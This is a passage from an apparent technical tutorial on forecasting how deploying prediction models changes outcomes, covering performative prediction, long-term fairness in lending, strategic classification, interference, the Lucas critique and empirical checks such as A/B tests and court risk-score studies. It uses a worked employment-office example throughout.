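Under the employment office's strict threshold, there is an optimal score for people with long gaps but no stable one. The optimal score is 0.50, which gets them training and gives an average squared error of 0.25. This score is still ten points too high, since only 40% of them stay unemployed with training. Retraining the model would lower the score to 0.40, which would end their training and raise the error to 0.28.

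Stability is easier to check than optimality. An organisation can collect data after deploying a model and see whether a refitted model does better on them. To check optimality, it would have to know how every other model would perform on a population that nobody has observed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that such models produce never contradict them. But if the loss is strongly curved and predictions have little influence on the data, every stable model lies close to every optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the parameters of a stable model and an optimal model differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data.

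A model can also have low overall loss while harming a minority of its users. Creager and colleagues describe an earlier model of repeated retraining in which people are more likely to leave a service if it misclassifies them. A poorly served minority therefore shrinks, and fitting it does less to reduce the loss of each new classifier. Overall accuracy can rise at the same time because fewer members of the minority remain to be misclassified.

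### Five steps of simulated lending

Hu and Zhang tested their method on 5,000 simulated loan applicants over five steps. Repaying a loan changed an applicant's features in one direction, defaulting changed them in the other, and being refused had neither effect. They compared their model with an ordinary logistic regression and with two versions that met standard fairness constraints on the pooled data.

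| Model | Long-term gap, step 1 | Long-term gap, step 5 | Short-term gap, step 5 | Accuracy, step 1 | Accuracy, step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.058 | 0.340 | 0.174 | 0.912 | 0.917 |
| With demographic parity | 0.180 | 0.481 | 0.232 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| With equal opportunity | 0.080 | 0.352 | 0.020 | 0.829 | 0.814 |
| Hu and Zhang's model | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.801 | 0.692 |

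The long-term gap shrank only with the model trained by repeated risk minimisation. With either of the two standard constraints, the gap at the last step was larger than with no constraint. A second test started from real credit card records from Taiwan. Over four steps, the long-term gap grew from 0.038 to 0.433 with logistic regression but fell from 0.064 to 0.003 with Hu and Zhang's model. Accuracy at the last step was 0.816 with logistic regression and 0.687 with Hu and Zhang's model.

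The drop in accuracy may partly result from the training setup. The two unfairness losses use the simulated population, but the loss for prediction errors uses the original data. The model therefore learns to be accurate for people as they were under the old decisions, even though its own decisions change them.

The simulation also makes the other models' gaps grow for a reason unrelated to lending. At every step, one group's features rise by 1.0 and the other's by 0.2, whatever the bank decides. This drift is an effect of the protected attribute on later features, which the path formula above leaves out. The drift probably accounts for some of the growth from 0.058 to 0.340. Hu and Zhang also gave the method the exact rule by which features change, which a real bank would not have.

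### Learning how people change from past data

Hu, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models*, remove the need to know that rule. Their method has three phases:

1. Fit a classifier that imitates the past decisions.
2. Fit a neural network that generates each person's next features from the current features, the decision and the protected attribute.
3. Replace the imitated decisions with a new decision model, generate the resulting histories, and train the new model on them.

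The third phase is a soft intervention inside a simulator. It assumes that the generator remains correct when someone else makes the decisions (autonomy) and that there are no hidden common causes.

The method is meant to make the two groups' features alike at some later step. It measures the difference by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that one group's features would have to move to match the other's distribution. For the employment office's yes-or-no feature, the distance is the difference between the two groups' shares of people with long gaps. Under the office's rule, this difference falls from 0.40 to 0.04 after one year. If the distance is small, any later decision model that ignores the protected attribute and responds smoothly to the features will make positive decisions at similar rates in both groups.

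A decision model can influence only the paths that pass through decisions. If the protected attribute also affects later features through other paths, the decisions have to offset that effect, which may require treating the groups differently. Hu, Wu and Zhang therefore penalise direct use of the protected attribute and look for a compromise, but they don't promise that the groups can become equal.

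The tests used simulated loans and the Taiwanese credit card records, each with 10,000 people and ten steps. The new method's long-term and short-term gaps were similar to or smaller than those of the 2022 method, even though the older method again received the true rules. Models with standard constraints or no constraints were more accurate, but their gaps were much larger than those of either method.

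These comparisons are easier on the new method than a real deployment would be. The same generator produced both the method's training data and the final evaluation data, so any mistake in how the generator represents people would affect both. The convergence theorem for strongly convex losses also does not, in general, cover the decision model, which is a neural network.

### Splitting a policy's effect into three parts

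Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, treat repeated decisions as a Markov decision process in which the next state depends only on the current state, the decision and the person's group. A policy π gives the probability of each decision in each state, and Lear and Zhang write its deployment as do(π). They compare how much each group's qualifications improve in total under π, and use two imaginary policies to break the difference between groups into parts. The first denies everyone the benefit. Under the second, people move from state to state as they would under π, but the analyst counts each step's gain as if nobody had received the benefit at that step.

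The employment office can apply this to two years of using its rule, counting someone as qualified if they have no long gap. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of qualified people.

| Part of the gain | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: this year's training improves this year's result | 21.4 | 12.6 | 8.8 |
| Indirect: earlier training changes where people start the year | −9.8 | −4.2 | −5.6 |
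| Spurious: change that would occur without training | 24.7 | −11.7 | 36.4 |
| Total | 36.3 | −3.3 | 39.6 |

Most of the difference would have arisen without any training. The indirect part is negative because people who found work in the first year have less room to improve in the second.

Women start 40 points behind men and end only 0.4 points behind under the office's rule. The rule would still be highly unequal by Lear and Zhang's basic criterion, which requires equal gains. But equal gains would have preserved the original gap. Lear and Zhang therefore offer a second version that includes the starting difference, and the office's rule nearly satisfies it.

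Lear and Zhang also consider benefit fairness, which requires that people who would benefit equally from a decision have the same chance of receiving it, whatever their group. The office's rule meets this requirement because everyone with a long gap benefits equally from the course and gets a place. The direct part still favours women by 8.8 points because more women have long gaps. Lear and Zhang show that benefit fairness makes the direct difference zero when both groups spend time in equally beneficial states.

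In three simulated lending environments, they trained policies by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error. Both their methods produced smaller differences in gains than three existing methods. The version without a benefit-fairness term earned the bank roughly as much as the existing methods, but adding the term tended to reduce profit. The direct part changed more during training than the indirect part, which suggests that a lender can adjust the immediate effects of its decisions more easily than the delayed ones.

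### Efficient policies that stop being efficient

Organisations often choose a policy by plotting their own loss against a measure of unfairness on historical data. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better on one measure without being worse on the other. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* whether Pareto-optimal policies remain good choices after each has changed the population.

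They study a bank that minimises

(1 − λ) × bank's loss + λ × unfairness

for different fairness weights λ. Each weight gives a pair of credit-score thresholds, one for each group. Their simulation draws 500,000 applicants from US credit-score statistics for white and Black consumers, applies each policy once, updates the scores, and applies the same policy again. Repayment raises a score by 75 points in the main setting, default lowers it by 150, and refusal lowers it by 50.

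A repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and a default costs it 5, so the bank breaks even on applicants with a five-in-six chance of repaying. A first loan to such an applicant earns nothing on average. But if she repays and her chance of repaying again rises to 90%, a second loan will earn 0.4 units on average. If she defaults, the bank can refuse her next time at no further cost. Lending to people at or just below the break-even point can therefore leave the bank with better customers.

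Valdrighi and colleagues first define unfairness as the refusal rate of the worse-off group. In the main setting, some fairer policy did at least as well on both measures as every policy with a fairness weight below about 0.19, and better on at least one. At that weight, the threshold for Black applicants was about 580, compared with 655 for a bank that ignores fairness, while the threshold for white applicants was unchanged. The cutoff weight fell to about 0.09 when repayment raised scores by only 37.5 points, and rose to about 0.27 when it raised them by 150.

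The result was different when unfairness meant the gap between the two groups' refusal rates. Policies could then reduce unfairness by refusing more white applicants, who made up 88% of the pool. The bank's loss after deployment was lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

Even in the first case, the comparison counts each policy's results only after the scores have changed, so it leaves out the bank's losses on the first round of loans. Lowering a threshold from 655 to 580 means lending to people on whom the bank expects to lose money at first. The simulation stops after one update, so it does not show how long the bank would take to recover that loss. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that group-specific thresholds may also face legal restrictions.

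Judging the bank by its accuracy can make a harmful policy look better. In another simulation, scores could never rise, and they fell by 150 points after a default. Giving fairness more weight led the bank to lend to more Black applicants who were likely to default. When they defaulted, their scores dropped, the bank refused them the next time, and these refusals counted as correct predictions. The bank's accuracy improved while Black applicants' average chance of repaying a loan fell. Under a measure that counted only profits and losses on loans the bank made, none of these policies improved on the one that ignored fairness.

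## What if deployment changes more than the decisions?

The employment office's forecast of 0.35 assumes that the new rule changes only who gets training. But a rule that covers 1,000 jobseekers may also affect the job market they compete in, what they tell their caseworkers and how the caseworkers spend their time.

### When training moves some people ahead of others

A training course may give people skills that let employers fill jobs that would otherwise stay vacant. Or it may only move trainees ahead of other applicants for the same jobs, so that a trainee who gets hired displaces someone else. Statisticians call it interference when one person's outcome depends on other people's treatment.

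Suppose people with long employment gaps compete for jobs mainly with one another, so that every 40 extra trainees among them raise the unemployment rate by one percentage point among both the trained and the untrained.

| Trainees among the 500 people with long gaps | Rate among the trained | Rate among the untrained | Rate in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
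| 300 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |

The row with 100 trainees matches the office's records. Under the new rule all 500 take the course, and their unemployment rate is 0.50 instead of the forecast 0.40. The recorded rate for untrained people is 0.60, so the effect of the course has halved, from 20 points to 10. Overall unemployment is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.40, so the rule lowers it by 2 points instead of 7.

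A lottery for places would not reveal this problem. Trained people do 20 points better than untrained people whether the office trains 100 people or 300, because part of the difference comes from harm to the untrained. To measure that harm, an analyst needs to compare several job markets with different shares of trainees.

In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran such an experiment on job-placement assistance for young, educated jobseekers in France. In each of 235 labour markets, they randomly set the share of jobseekers to assign to the programme at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, then chose those jobseekers at random. This design lets researchers compare people who got no help in markets where many others did with people in markets where nobody did.

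After eight months, jobseekers assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have a stable job than those who were not. But the gains were temporary, and Crépon and colleagues found that they seemed to come partly at the expense of eligible jobseekers who got no help. This displacement seemed greater in weak labour markets and in those where jobseekers competed mainly with other educated workers. The programme seems to have had very little net benefit. A course that teaches new skills might displace fewer people than help with finding a job.

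An analyst can add the number of trainees to the causal graph, with an arrow into everyone's outcome. But the office's records all come from one job market and contain only one value of that variable. Even 1,000 such records count as only one observation of it, so the analyst can't use them to estimate how strong the effect is.

### When people adapt to the rule

Displacement can happen even if no jobseeker knows the rule. Research on strategic classification covers cases where people know the rule and change their features to get a better decision.

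Once jobseekers learn that people with long gaps get training places, some may leave a short job off their CVs. Suppose 100 of the 500 people without long gaps do so. The office still has 500 places and assigns them by lot among the 600 people who now appear to have long gaps. The unemployment rate is 0.3625 instead of 0.35, because some places go to people the course helps less. Among trainees, it is 0.375 instead of 0.40, although the course works as before.

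*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes this kind of gaming from improvement, in which people change something that affects the outcome. In its example, a company screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people more skilled, applicants who contribute more in order to get hired become better engineers, but if skilled people just tend to contribute more, the extra contributions raise the score without improving the applicants' skills.

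Their framework has three steps:

1. A person with features x chooses the change a that maximises f(x + a) − c(a; x), where f is the classifier's output and c is the cost of the change.
2. The analyst treats that change as an intervention on the person's features and asks what her outcome would then be, given the features she started with.
3. The analyst averages over the population and subtracts the original average outcome. If the result is positive, the classifier encourages improvement. Otherwise, it encourages gaming.

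The incentives a classifier creates depend on how hard each change is to make as well as on the causal graph, so checking whether the classifier uses causes of the outcome is not enough. An exam grade does not cause skill, but a firm that hires by grades still encourages learning if studying is an easier way to get a good grade than cheating.

Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as finding the direction of causal arrows. Suppose an analyst knows that two variables are directly linked but not which one causes the other. She asks for a rule that would improve the second variable if people could change only the first. Such a rule exists exactly when the first variable causes the second, so asking once per link reveals the direction of every arrow in the graph. Analysts generally cannot determine these directions from observational data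 alone, so they generally cannot design good incentives from such data alone either.

The proof assumes that for every arrow, some change to the cause would raise the average value of the effect. Miller and colleagues show that this assumption holds for a broad family of models. They also stress that good incentives are still possible under the theorem, though unlikely without some causal reasoning.

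Gaming and improvement affect different parts of a deployment forecast. If people improve a recorded cause of the outcome, the distribution of features changes, but the outcome rate for each combination of features and decision can stay the same. If they game a feature, those outcome rates change too, as they did when jobseekers hid short jobs.

Adaptation can also be harder for some groups than for others. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) finds the lowest-effort set of changes that would get a rejected mortgage applicant approved. Rejected women needed more effort than rejected men, even when the lending model met standard fairness criteria. If applicants respond to the model, a disparity that seemed to be gone in the old data could return.

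People can adapt only to what they know about a rule. In *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026) consider institutions that disclose one model and use another, such as a bank that publishes a simple credit score but sets loan terms with a more complex one. Such an institution can lower its loss by choosing the two models separately.

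In the biased-coin example, where predictions push the coin towards the side they favour, the best single model had an average squared error of 0.183. If an institution publicly predicts the favoured side with certainty, the true probability of that side becomes 0.80. If the institution privately predicts 0.80, its error is then only 0.16. An analyst therefore needs to know what people believe about the rule to forecast how they will adapt.

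### Changes in records, applicants and staff

A deployment can also have effects that nobody intends. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes several. A system that predicts how urgently patients need care may change when they arrive at the hospital. A bank that lends according to a model's predictions may exclude everyone it refused from the model's next training data.

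The employment office could have similar problems. If word spreads that people with long gaps get training, more of them may register. If their share rises from 50% to 60%, unemployment will be 0.36, even when the forecast for each group is exactly right.

Staff may also work differently. Suppose caseworkers used to interview everyone before assigning places and gave useful job advice during the interview. If the office drops the interviews and this raises every group's unemployment rate by two points, overall unemployment will be 0.37. The lost advice would have caused the increase, but someone who only compared the forecast with the result might conclude that the course was less effective than expected.

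### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas described a version of this problem in economics in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He argued that the statistical models then in use could not be used to predict the effects of a new economic policy, because they held people's behaviour fixed while the policy changed. People decide how much to save or invest partly based on what they expect the government to do, so a change of policy also changes their behaviour.

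Lucas proposed writing the economy as two equations:

x = G(y, λ, η)

y_next = F(y, x, θ(λ), ε)

Here y is the state of the economy, x is the government's action, λ describes its policy rule, and η and ε are random disturbances. Changing λ in the first equation is a soft intervention, because the action still depends on the state of the economy and on chance. The critique is that the parameters of people's behaviour, θ(λ), depend on the rule.

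One of his examples is a tax credit for investment. Firms hurry to invest if they expect the credit to be frequent but always brief, but have no reason to hurry if they expect it to be rare but permanent. Using plausible values for interest and depreciation, Lucas calculated that introducing the credit would have about seven times as much effect in the first case. The effect of the same credit therefore depends on the rule for when it is offered and how long it lasts.

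His best-known example concerns inflation. Suppose production rises above its trend only when inflation is higher than people expect. While average inflation is steady, the records will show a reliable link between higher inflation and higher production. But if the government raises average inflation permanently, people come to expect it and the extra production disappears.

Lucas thought economists might still be able to estimate θ(λ) from past data if a government announces a clear rule and people understand it. If the government instead makes a series of unexplained decisions, people learn the new policy only gradually and their response is unpredictable. The same argument favours telling jobseekers how the office assigns training places, even though some may then game the rule.

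His critique covers adaptation better than displacement, because people with long gaps who lose jobs to trainees may not have changed their expectations or behaviour.

### Adding more soft interventions

An analyst who expects other mechanisms to change can replace P(x) and P(y | x, d) as well as P(d | x). The office's rule supplies only P(d | x), so the other two must come from experiments, other offices or guesses. Without data from experiments or other offices, the analyst can still try several scenarios, such as a larger share of people with long gaps or a weaker course. Fang and colleagues represent what applicants do with additive shifts, a kind of soft intervention. Each shift adds a term to the equation for one feature and then affects other features, as when a higher income reduces the debt-to-income ratio.

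In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) use soft interventions to represent changes in an agent's environment. Their method can turn any distribution of a variable with finitely many values into any other. A drawback of this flexibility is that two different interventions can produce the same distribution.

Suppose the share of jobseekers with a recorded long gap rises from 50% to 75%. This could happen because half of the people without long gaps hid a job, or because all of them did and half of the people with long gaps made up a job to look more employable. If everyone with a recorded gap gets training, the office needs 750 places either way. But unemployment is 0.3375 in the first case and 0.375 in the second, because half of the people with long gaps, who benefit most from the course, then miss it.

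Ceriscioli and Mohan handle this uncertainty by assigning a probability to each possible intervention and updating it as observations arrive. They prove that planning keeps the mathematical structure that standard algorithms rely on. The planner must still specify in advance which interventions are possible and how likely each one is.

### Drawing arrows between mechanisms

Modelling each change as a separate soft intervention does not explain why one mechanism changes when another does. If the office revised its rule, the analyst would have to guess everyone's response again. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with mechanised graphs, which add a node for each variable's mechanism. Arrows between these nodes show which mechanisms a decision-maker takes into account when choosing a decision rule. These arrows contradict the usual assumption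 that mechanisms are independent.

Employers might change how they hire in response to the office's rule. When caseworkers chose the trainees, two thirds of trainees had no long gap, compared with 43% of untrained people, so a course on someone's CV was a mildly good sign. Under the new rule, every trainee has a long gap. Employers who learn this may stop favouring trainees. A mechanised graph represents this response with an arrow from the office's training rule to the employers' hiring rule.

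Hammond and colleagues distinguish two kinds of intervention by their timing. A pre-policy intervention happens before other decision-makers choose their policies, so they can adapt to it. The analyst changes the game and then solves it. A post-policy intervention happens after everyone has chosen, so nobody adapts, and the analyst solves the original game and then changes the result. The office's forecast of 0.35 is a post-policy answer. It might be right only until employers learn about the rule and stop reading CVs as they used to.

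Their main example shows how much the timing can matter. Half of all workers are hard-working and half are lazy, and a firm's hiring system can see only whether a worker went to university. The payoffs are as follows:

- A job is worth 5 to a worker.
- University costs a hard-working person 1 and a lazy person 2.
- The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from rejecting a hard worker.

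In one equilibrium (a situation where nobody gains by changing only their own policy), no worker goes to university and the hiring system would reject anyone who did. Suppose a law forces everyone to go. If the system does not adapt, nobody gets a job and the average worker loses 1.5. If it does adapt, it hires everyone, since half of them are hard-working, and the average worker gains 3.5.

In the original version, either all decision-makers know about an intervention in time to adapt, or none do. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the method to interventions that only some decision-makers can see. For example, large employers might hear about the office's rule while small ones do not.

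Mechanised graphs require strong assumptions about people. The analyst must state what each decision-maker wants and how they choose, usually by assuming that everyone responds in the best possible way to everyone else. The basic version also assumes that everyone knows the probabilities and payoffs. Even then, there may be more than one answer. The university example has three types of equilibrium, with average payoffs to workers of 5, 4 and 3.5, and the graph doesn't determine which one will occur.

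In this framework, arrows between mechanisms lead only into decision rules. To represent displacement, an analyst would therefore need to add employers' hiring decisions and a limited number of vacancies to the graph.

### Estimating the distribution map directly

An organisation can also do without the graph and estimate the distribution map by deploying different models and measuring what happens. The map covers displacement, adaptation and side effects.

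The office could do something similar for its threshold. Its model gives only two scores, so every threshold leads to one of three rules: train everyone, train only people with long gaps, or train nobody. Three deployments would be enough to try them all. But most models have many parameters, each with a continuous range of values. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that finding the model with the lowest loss after deployment usually requires exploring the entire map, even when similar models have similar effects.

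Each measurement is also an experiment on real people. If the office tried one rule per year, changes in the economy would be mixed up with the effects of the rules, and jobseekers' experience of one rule could affect how they responded to the next. Testing different rules in different towns at the same time would avoid much of this but require many separate job markets, like those in the French experiment.

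Researchers often reduce the number of deployments needed by assuming a form for the map. In an example from Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, demand for an airline's tickets falls in proportion to the price increase. A few deployments are then enough to estimate the slope, but the forecast for an untried price depends on the relationship being linear.

### Testing whether predictions alter outcomes

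Before doing any of this, an organisation may want to know whether its predictions affect outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that it can run before it trains or deploys a model:

1. Toss a coin to give each person a prediction of 0 or 1.
2. Let staff act on the predictions as they normally would.
3. Record the outcomes and use a standard statistical test to compare the two groups.

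Without the coin toss, the two groups would have different prospects, so their outcomes would differ even if nobody ever saw the predictions.

Gower-Winter and Krempl also estimate how many people each group needs. If α₀ and α₁ are the outcome rates in the two groups and s is their sum, the number for a test at the 5% level is

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2 × (α₀ − α₁)²)

Suppose again that caseworkers train 80% of people with a "high risk" label and 10% of those with a "low risk" label. With random labels, the unemployment rates would be 0.35 and 0.4375, and the formula gives about 240 people per group. With groups that size, the average result would be only just statistically significant, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the office would need about 490 people per group, nearly all of its 1,000 jobseekers.

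If caseworkers mostly ignored the labels and the rates differed by only one point, the formula would require about 19,000 people per group. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for settings where the effect is too small to detect with the number of people available.

They tried the test on records from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had randomly placed some recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014), but they found no effect in the women's data (p = 0.87). The effect for men was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records. An item's position is not really a prediction about a person, so we can learn more from this study about the statistics than about how people respond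 to predictions.

A negative result does not prove that predictions have no effect, because the test compares only overall averages. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that it can miss effects that vary between people. If a "high risk" label lowered unemployment by 20 points among people with long gaps and raised it by 20 points among the others, the averages could be equal.

A positive result can also mislead if people compete for the same jobs. If the course only moves trainees ahead of other jobseekers, people labeled "high risk" will do better than people labeled "low risk", but total unemployment will stay the same.

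## Have such forecasts been tested against real deployments?

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulations, in which researchers generate the post-deployment data themselves. Testing the assumptions behind a forecast requires comparing the forecast with an actual rollout. A brief literature search found one large-scale study that did this, for online product recommendations, and none for a score used by a public service, though others may exist. Nobody can check the Swiss forecasts this way, because they concern hypothetical allocations of people who registered in 2003.

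### What a simulated deployment can show

Hu and colleagues used the same causal graph to forecast a deployment and to simulate it, so the simulation could not reveal mistakes in the graph. Hu and Zhang likewise trained and evaluated their model with the same rule for how applicants' features change. They acknowledge that a graph learned from data could introduce errors.

The employment office could run the same kind of simulation. Its analyst would draw thousands of imaginary jobseekers, apply the new rule and generate outcomes from the four unemployment rates in the old records. About 35% of these jobseekers would stay unemployed, as forecast. The simulation would still give 35% if the course did nothing for people with long employment gaps and caseworkers had picked the keenest of them to attend, but the true rate under the rule would then be 43%.

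Such simulations can still reveal mistakes in the algebra or the code, and show whether a method works with a realistic number of records. A harder test would use a simulator that breaks the method's assumptions, for example by including keenness but hiding it from the method. Even then, the analyst would choose which assumptions to break and by how much.

### Finding out which part of a forecast was wrong

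A real rollout tests several things at once. The final unemployment rate depends on whom caseworkers send to training and on how well people do with and without it. Suppose the office forecasts a rate of 0.35 and observes 0.41. Its new records show that caseworkers trained 60% of the people with long gaps and 20% of the others, instead of everyone and no one. With these training rates, the earlier formula gives

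0.45 − 0.10 × 0.60 − 0.025 × 0.20 = 0.385

So 3.5 points of the 6-point error come from the wrong distribution of decisions. The other 2.5 points must come from outcomes that differed from the old records. Possible reasons include a hidden common cause, competition for the same jobs or a weaker economy. A comparison group that kept the old practice during the same year would help rule out a weaker economy as the cause.

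A forecast total can also be correct because two errors cancel. If caseworkers trained 80% and 10% of the two groups, the formula would give 0.3675. If a stronger job market then lowered everyone's rate by 1.75 points, the office would observe 0.35.

### Thirty-nine live tests of product recommendations

Technology companies often compare two systems with an A/B test, which randomly splits users or page views between them, usually for several weeks. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) used 39 such tests at the advertising company Criteo to check estimates made from the old system's data alone. The tests covered a few hundred billion recommendations and measured clicks.

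A recommender system chooses a ranked list of products to show, and replacing the system is a soft intervention on that choice. The researchers reweighted the old system's records in the same way as the employment office.

There are so many possible lists that some weights become enormous. The usual remedy is to cap the weights, here at 100. In one test that the researchers examined closely, they needed a cap below 100 to keep random error small enough to detect a 1% change, but a cap above 10²³ to guarantee a small enough bias.

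They therefore compared four ways of handling the weight that the cap removes. In the table, precision is the share of predicted improvements that the live test confirmed.

| How the estimate treats the removed weight | Correlation with live results | Precision | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As if it brought no clicks | −0.15 | 0.28 | 64% |
| As if it performed like the remaining weight overall | 0.24 | 0.47 | 33% |
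| As if it performed like the remaining weight in similar cases | 0.36 | 0.53 | 28% |
| With a separate correction for each page view | 0.49 | 0.56 | 16% |

The first method penalises a new system for the lists it shows much more often than the old one, which are the changes that its designers hoped would help. The second can fail when groups of customers differ. In an example from the paper, registered customers make up 10% of the total and have an average value of 10, while the others have an average value of 1. A new system raises the value of registered customers to 12, so the overall average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. But the cap removes 30% of the weight for registered customers and none for the others. The second method then gives

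(0.1 × 0.7 × 12 + 0.9 × 1) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) = 1.8

and wrongly suggests that the new system is worse. Correcting each group separately gives 2.1.

Even the best method's estimates, with a correlation of 0.49, accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in live results. Random error in the live results probably lowered the correlation somewhat. With only 39 tests, the correlation is uncertain by about 0.13 in either direction.

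The conditions were also unusually favourable for reweighting. The old system chose lists partly at random and recorded each list's probability, so no hidden common cause could distort the weights. Software applied the new rule exactly. The estimates used data from the control group of each live test, so users' behaviour had little time to change. The study therefore tests whether reweighting predicts the final outcome when the new decisions are known and the effects are stable. The employment office has none of these advantages, but it chooses between only two decisions, so its largest weight is 5.

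Offline and live comparisons often agree only weakly in this field. *Recommender Systems* (2023) calls this an open problem, although companies routinely use offline results to choose which systems to test live. That observation covers all kinds of offline comparison, including simple accuracy measures. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (2026) combines the two approaches, using offline estimation to reduce the random error in live tests.

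### What judges do with risk scores

In courts, the least certain part of a forecast is often the new distribution of decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes what its authors believe was the first randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in real criminal cases. In randomly selected cases, a judge deciding whether to release someone before trial received scores from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment, along with a recommendation.

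Comparing decisions with and without the scores shows how the judge responds to them, and comparing what defendants do afterwards shows the effect on the final outcome. The design may underestimate the judge's response if the same judge decides cases with and without scores, because experience with the scores could change how the judge decides without them. A trial like this can provide the decision rates that a forecaster would otherwise have to guess, but it tests a forecast only if someone makes one beforehand.

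*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied the adoption of risk scores in sentencing. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but systematically departed from the accompanying recommendations, which suggests that they had other goals. The study found no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration. Judges were explicitly told that the scores were supposed to reduce prison populations, according to the abstract of Stevenson's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021) at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

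In an earlier version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac found that people with higher scores received longer sentences and people with lower scores received shorter ones. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

This study provides evidence about the new decisions and the final outcome. It suggests that a forecast that assumed strict compliance would have been wrong about the decisions, and that even a correct estimate of the judges' first responses could become outdated. If the employment office's caseworkers mostly followed the rule at first, then went halfway back to their old habits, the unemployment rate would rise from 0.3675 to about 0.394.

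Officials' discretion also matters for scores that include a fairness constraint. Liu and colleagues cite Bo Cowgill and Megan Stevenson's argument that building social preferences into predictions can backfire, because officials with different preferences may ignore the predictions altogether.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Some deployments leave too few records to test each part of a forecast. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each student to predict who would fail to graduate on time. Twice a year, schools received a list of students with a green, yellow or red label beside each name, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023).

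Liu and colleagues report that the department did not tell schools how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response. The records therefore contain X, R and Y but not the schools' decisions, D. Researchers can compare graduation rates with and without the system, but they can't tell whether a disappointing result occurred because schools ignored the labels or because the help they gave labelled students didn't work. They also can't use the old records to forecast the effect of a new rule for assigning help, because the formula requires the outcome rate for each decision.

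*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) is the first large-scale evaluation of the system, based on nearly a decade of data and models. Juan Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that because Wisconsin is highly segregated, data about whole schools or districts can predict dropout just as reliably as individual scores.

Suppose 30% of students drop out of one school and 2% drop out of another of the same size. Giving extra help to everyone at the first school would reach 15 of every 16 future dropouts without any individual scores. Choosing students by school and choosing them by individual score are different soft interventions, but they could have similar effects. In the version published in 2025, Perdomo and colleagues add that their argument holds even if individual predictions are highly accurate and schools have effective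 ways to help.

Other evidence on early warning systems is more encouraging. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence from Faria and colleagues that such systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. Like the Wisconsin evaluation, this kind of experiment tests the final outcome, so it shows that warnings can help but not that the size of the effect could have been predicted.

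### When a model stays accurate but does harm

Organisations often monitor a deployed model by checking whether its predictions are still accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can be misleading. In its main example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients dying of cancer, because of the side effects. It fits a model of six-month survival and decides to treat only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

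The example has no numbers, so suppose that half of the patients have fast-growing tumours and half have slow-growing ones. Radiotherapy raises survival from 20% to 40% for the first group and makes no difference for the second. The hospital used to give it to everyone.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survival, everyone | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
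| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks people, is here the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a more favorable prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The new rule withholds a useful treatment from the patients who already had worse prospects, which widens the gap between the two groups. The model therefore ranks patients better than before, but one in ten of all patients now dies within six months when they would have survived under the old practice.

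The theorem behind this example covers a simple setting:

- The model uses one yes-or-no feature, and treatment and outcome also have two values each.
- The old practice was to treat everyone or to treat no one.
- The new rule uses a threshold on the prediction and treats only one of the two groups.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

Under these conditions, only one group's treatment changes. The AUC rises if the outcomes of the two groups move further apart and falls if they move closer together. Whether a rise or a fall in AUC is good for patients depends on the old practice and on whom the hospital now treats.

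| New rule | Old practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
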